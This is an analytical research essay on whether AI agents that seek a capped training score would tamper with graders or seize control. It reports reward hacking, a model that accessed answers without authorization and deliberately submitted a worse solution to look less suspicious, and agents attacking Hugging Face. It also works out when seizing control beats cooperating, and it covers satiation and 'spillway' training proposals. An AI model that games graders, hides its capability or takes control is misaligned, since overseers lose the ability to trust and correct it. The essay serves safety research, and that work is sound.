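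The first result is good evidence that learning one hack can make a model more responsive to graders in general, because the invented documents never mentioned editing tests and the coding style had nothing to do with the hack. But the second model, Kimi, had learned to cheat in the same way and still responded fairly little to the grader's preferences. Redwood's researchers had independently noticed that Kimi learned reward-seeking more slowly and reasoned about it less openly. Its weak response may also be partly because the documents described OpenAI's grader, and Kimi isn't an OpenAI model. So models that learn the same hack can differ greatly in how much they respond to graders in general.

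Højmark and colleagues also cite some evidence from inside a model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to hack differently from those that aren't. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This goes beyond the planning found in the Sokoban network, because the model chooses its actions partly by using its representation of the grader. It still doesn't show that the model compares the expected grades of different plans, or that small differences between them would affect its choice.

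### Watching for the point where a model stops

The most relevant experiment for a capped return would test what a model does once it has secured, or nearly secured, full marks. One incident comes close. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for its task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

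A score-seeking model could give up part of its score, as this one did, to reduce the risk of losing all of it. Suppose a perfect submission has a 20% chance of being investigated and marked 0, while one that scores 0.95 has a 1% chance. The expected returns are 0.8 and about 0.94, so a maximizer would submit the worse solution. A model that wanted to avoid being caught for some other reason would do the same. The incident shows a model weighing the risk to its result, at least in words, but the risk it had in mind was probably much larger than a fraction of a percent.

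A controlled experiment could use a coding agent that has finished its work and still has plenty of time and compute. In one condition, researchers would truthfully tell it that the grader has recorded full marks and that nothing can change them. An agent that believed them would have no reason to keep checking its work for the sake of the grade. Any further checking could come from habit, concern for the software or distrust of the researchers.

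In the other conditions, the grade would still be undecided. The researchers would tell the agent that its chance of failing was 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, and offer it a check that cuts that chance by nine-tenths. If the check has no downside, a strict maximizer should use it every time. A policy for which a 99% chance of passing is good enough should stop using it once the chance of failing is low enough, and a policy that checks its work out of habit should use it about equally often in every condition.

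Since the maximizer and the habitual checker would look alike, the researchers could then deduct 0.001 from the grade whenever the model runs the check. At a 1% chance of failure, the check adds 0.009 to the expected return, which is more than the deduction. At 0.1%, it adds only 0.0009, which is less. A maximizer should stop checking somewhere between those two levels, and at a different level if the deduction changes. There is no reason to expect a habitual checker to follow the deduction so closely.

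The last step would be to replace the permitted check with a forbidden one, such as reading the grader's private files. An agent that reads them when it otherwise has a 1% chance of success is behaving like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If it still reads them when its chance is already 99.9%, to gain less than a tenth of a percentage point, it would be behaving as the certainty-seeking argument predicts. The experiment only works if the agent believes the stated probabilities and doesn't treat the files as a trap, which may be harder to arrange with each new generation of models.

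## How far a policy that seeks a capped score would go

Suppose that outcome-based training does produce a score-seeker that strictly maximizes its expected grade, and that no grade can exceed 1. It can cooperate by doing the task and leaving the grading to its developers, or it can seize control of the grading by anything from editing a score file to disabling everyone who might correct the file. A successful seizure still earns only a grade of 1, and a failed one earns 0.

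Let q be the chance that cooperating earns the full grade, and s the chance that a seizure works. If the grade is either 1 or 0, these are also the expected returns, so a score-seeking policy gains by seizing only if s is greater than q. If q is 0.98, a seizure needs a better than 0.98 chance of working. If control would be worth 1,000 to an agent with an ambitious goal, and successful cooperation is still worth 1, that agent should seize whenever 1,000 × s is greater than 0.98, so its threshold is about 0.001.

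The cap discourages gambles, but it doesn't discourage safe tampering. If the agent can edit the score file with a 99% chance of success, editing already beats cooperating. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt costs the agent its whole grade. Suppose instead that developers notice a failed attempt with probability d and give a grade of 0, and that otherwise the agent goes back to cooperating. Seizing is then worth s + (1 − s)(1 − d)q, and the threshold becomes

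s > dq / (1 − (1 − d)q).

With q at 0.98, the threshold falls to 0.83 if developers notice 10% of failed attempts, and to 0.33 if they notice 1%. So a capped score protects developers mainly when a failed seizure would put the score at risk.

### One episode or all of them

Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so one episode can include work from many transcripts. An agent whose episode consists of building one training environment probably can't seize anything large before it is graded. But as Redwood Research points out, taking over becomes a much more plausible way to get a high score if the agent regards its whole deployment as one episode.

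An agent might also care about its total score over all future episodes. This alone doesn't lower the threshold, because a longer future multiplies the value of both cooperation and seizure. The threshold falls if the agent expects that cooperation will eventually stop earning a score, for example because its developers replace it, and that a seizure would secure every later score. Suppose that after each episode there is a 1% chance that cooperation stops earning a score for good, and that a failed seizure forfeits everything.

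| Episodes the agent cares about | Chance of success above which seizing pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |

If the agent also had a 1% chance of losing control after each episode, the threshold would be 0.98 in every row. The agent therefore has to believe that its own control would last longer than its developers' goodwill.

An agent with a longer horizon can also wait. If it expects to become more capable, it can cooperate for a hundred episodes and seize control in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to wait for a later one, so its attempts are more likely to come early, while developers can still notice and stop them. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of safety in the agent with the longer horizon.

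Developers can influence the horizon through the tasks they assign. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests splitting a huge assignment, such as advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, among many agents with small budgets and separate rewards. Developers have a reason not to split the work this way, because the agents would coordinate less well. Training an AI on its real work could lengthen the horizon if the reward reflected the success of the whole deployment and the AI came to treat the deployment as one episode.

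### Poor odds and overconfidence

The threshold is high only when honest work is likely to succeed. If the agent has a 30% chance of completing its task honestly, a seizure with a 31% chance of success is the better option. If the task is impossible, as it was for many of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, any seizure with a chance of success is better than honest work. An agent with a 0.1% chance of finishing its task honestly has the same threshold as the ambitious agent above, even though its score is capped.

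The agent acts on its own estimates, and language models tend to overestimate their abilities. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to predict their own success, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its success rate on 1,140 Python tasks, although most could predict better than chance which tasks they would solve.

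Models seem to be more overconfident on harder tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a computer-terminal task and estimated their chance of solving it before taking any action. The best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The worst, a small Qwen model, overestimated by 38 and 41 points. The models lowered their predictions on the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

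An agent that overrates its chance of seizing control may also overrate its chance of doing the task. These errors partly cancel if its grade depends on its own skill, but not if developers have promised a reward regardless of how well it does, since only the seizure then depends on its skill. If GLM-5.2's 15-point overconfidence applied to a seizure, it would estimate its chance at 98% when the true figure was 83%. However, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are averages over ordinary tasks, and they don't show how often a model is wrong when its stated confidence is 98%.

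### Satiation

Developers could make gambling less attractive by raising what the agent expects to get from cooperating. Mallen proposed in 2026 that they satiate AIs, giving them nearly everything they want that takes few resources to provide, as long as nobody catches them undermining developers' control. He compares an unintended preference that is this easy to satisfy to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger causes little trouble where people can get food honestly.

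To find out what to pay, developers would run honest experiments on tasks like the ones the AI does in deployment. In the version Redwood Research describes, they would offer the AI a choice between

- a guaranteed payment, with an optional bonus for doing the task well
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome, such as no payment.

They would adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI was roughly indifferent, and repeat this on other tasks, because an AI might want different things in a chat than in a coding project. In deployment, they would make that payment after each task unless they caught the AI subverting their control.

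Developers could offer the AI cash or a donation, but the main candidate is reward. If the AI seeks a training update based on a reward of 1, regardless of whether anyone uses the updated weights, developers can compute the update and leave the deployed model unchanged. Doing this for every output would add about 70% to the cost of running the model.

Mallen illustrates the proposal with an AI called Alex, which wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything that carried more than a 1% risk of getting 0. He admits that such a specific preference is implausible. The example implies that the value Alex places on outcomes is capped slightly above 1. If a reward of 1 were the best possible outcome, Alex would refuse every gamble, however small the risk. An agent that accepts a risk of up to 1% must value the prize at about 1/0.99, or 1.01.

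Taking over is worthwhile for Alex only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that developers will pay. If it is 99% confident, the threshold is 0.98, however hard its tasks are. Without the payment, the threshold might be 0.3 if Alex expected to fail most of its tasks.

In a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, developers penalize Alex for the misbehaviour they catch. Alex learns to avoid only what they might catch, and takes over once it is confident enough. Mallen thinks satiation could interrupt this process, because Alex would have less to gain from subversion and less reason to hide what it wants.

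Finding out what an AI wants may be the hardest step at present. When Mallen tried a rough version on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having such preferences. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a charity donation, and in the other it declined both options. In its summarized reasoning, the model denied being a reward-seeker, which suggested to Mallen that it thought such a preference would be unwelcome, though it may also not have had one.

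### Hidden goals, disbelief and lost effort

An AI may have ambitions that the experiments don't reveal. If a successful takeover would also achieve a hidden goal worth as much to the AI as its score, the threshold halves, from 0.98 to 0.49. Satiation could also give hidden goals more influence. In Mallen's example, an AI's motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy ones, the AI acts almost as though it were entirely ambitious, except that it would still lose what they give it if they caught it.

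The AI may also doubt the promise. At 50% confidence that developers will keep it, Alex's threshold falls to about 0.5. An AI has some reason for doubt, because developers control much of what it sees and learns, and could plant a false belief that they had always kept their promises. The promise might seem least credible when developers are about to stop needing the AI's trust. Outsiders can make promises too, and an AI that wants only a high score might help whoever seems most likely to provide one, including a person or another AI trying to take power from its developers.

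Reviewers of the proposal disagreed most about whether satiated AIs would work less hard. In theory, developers could avoid this by guaranteeing a score of 0.99 and letting the quality of the work decide the last 0.01. An expected-return maximizer with nothing better to do would work as hard for that 0.01 as for the whole score. But Mallen thinks a real AI might stop after its code failed the tests ten times, because a preference for efficiency would outweigh the small remaining gain. More training could restore the effort, but it might also make the AI care less about losing the guaranteed 0.99.

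Mallen notes that it would be partly reassuring if an AI stopped working hard once its score was nearly full. If it won't work harder for the last bit of score, it is unclear why it would take over to get it. The certainty-seeking argument requires an agent that still cares about the last 0.01, and such an agent would keep working. So the AIs that satiation makes lazy are probably not the ones the argument describes, although a lazy AI could still have a separate, ambitious goal.

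### Teaching a model a motive that developers can satisfy

Satiation doesn't help with cheating that has become a reflex. A model that ends every difficult program with an exit code of zero may do so regardless of the score it expects. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* therefore proposes teaching a model, before reinforcement learning, to want a high score on its current task. This motive is named after the channel that lets excess water past a dam safely. The hope is that when flawed grading rewards cheating, training will strengthen this motive instead of a more dangerous one or a set of reflexes. In deployment, developers would tell the model that its score was already at the maximum, so that its other motives, ideally good ones, would determine what it did.

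The proposed motive is a desire for the score that the developers' chosen function would give the work, capped at 1, regardless of what anyone records. A student with this attitude would be satisfied with an essay that deserved full marks even if the teacher wrote down the wrong grade. Such a model would gain nothing by editing the score file, but it might still want to influence which function the developers chose. One risk of the proposal is that it could make cheating more common during training. Another is that a model with a unified desire for score would probably plan better in unfamiliar situations than one with scattered reflexes.

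*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* tests the idea on Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI that mildly prefers a score of 1 and is indifferent to anything higher. They then gave it a "warm start" of 200 examples in which PRISM-4 was told that its desire for score was unsatisfied, reasoned about this and cheated. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems that each had one faulty test, so a correct program always failed. The model could see the tests and pass by hardcoding the answers.

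During this training, the prompt described the model's desire for score as unsatisfied, but on ten held-out problems it described the desire as satisfied.

| Method | Cheating on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Spillway training with the warm start | about 10% |
| Spillway training without the warm start | about 100% |
| Inoculation prompting with a general instruction to cheat | about 50% |
| Inoculation prompting that named the exact cheat | about 0% |

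The drop to 10% is encouraging, but it may not show that the model sought a score and stopped once it had enough. Commenters pointed out that the model could have learned to cheat after one prompt and not after another, and suggested repeating the experiment with arbitrary labels in place of "satiated" and "unsatiated". The comparison with inoculation prompting is also uneven, because the models trained with inoculation prompting had no extra training beforehand. The warm start used the same cheat that reinforcement learning later rewarded, and developers often couldn't arrange that match in practice. The model also cheated on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest answer would have earned full marks too, so the researchers concluded that it hadn't properly learned the intended motive.

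A variation mentioned in a footnote would test the certainty-seeking argument more directly. Developers could truthfully guarantee the model a score of at least 0.99 and let its work determine the rest. If cheating was safe and the only way to get the last 0.01, a strict maximizer would cheat as often as it did with the whole score at stake. A model that cheated much less would be treating 0.99 as nearly enough.

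Training an agent to satisfy a need can also go wrong when the agent controls how the need is met. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, agents that learned to reset their own needs did worse than agents trained without the extra signal. A modest penalty for resetting was enough to make them do the task again.

### When seizure is almost certain to work

Satiation would not stop an AI that can take control with very little risk, as Mallen acknowledges. Suppose cooperation still gives the AI a 0.98 chance of getting the maximum score, but the AI has become so capable that seizing control would work with probability 0.9999. Seizing control then raises its expected score by about 0.02. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls this outcome enforcement. The AI may want very little, but securing it by force is more reliable than depending on unpredictable people during an upheaval.

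The certainty-seeking argument applies here too. The doubt is about whether the developers will keep their promise, whereas for Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent it was about whether people would interfere. Developers could make their promise more reliable, perhaps through institutions that would pay even if the company changed its mind. Raising the chance of payment from 0.98 to 0.999 would raise the threshold to 0.999. But an AI that kept improving could pass that threshold as well, and human institutions are rarely reliable enough to raise it to 0.9999.

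Strict maximization helps developers when seizing control is less likely than cooperating to reach the capped score, and harms them when it is more likely. If cooperation succeeds 98% of the time, an agent that ranks options exactly will refuse a seizure with a 97% chance of success. An agent that ignores differences of less than three percentage points might attempt it, because it treats the two options as equally good. If the seizure's chance of success rises to 99.99%, the strict agent seizes control, while the other still has no reason to prefer doing so.

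The same difference affects how developers should award the score. If they promise a score of 1 whatever the AI does, an agent that fully believes them gains nothing by seizing control. But suppose a strict maximizer is only 99.99% sure of the promise. A failed seizure would no longer lower its score, because the promise covers failed seizures too, so its threshold for trying falls from nearly 1 to 0. It should try any seizure with some chance of working, for a gain of at most 0.0001. Developers should make this agent's score depend on good behaviour. An agent that ignores such tiny gains would have no score-related reason to seize control under the unconditional promise, and it wouldn't need to worry about whether its work looked harmless enough to earn the score.
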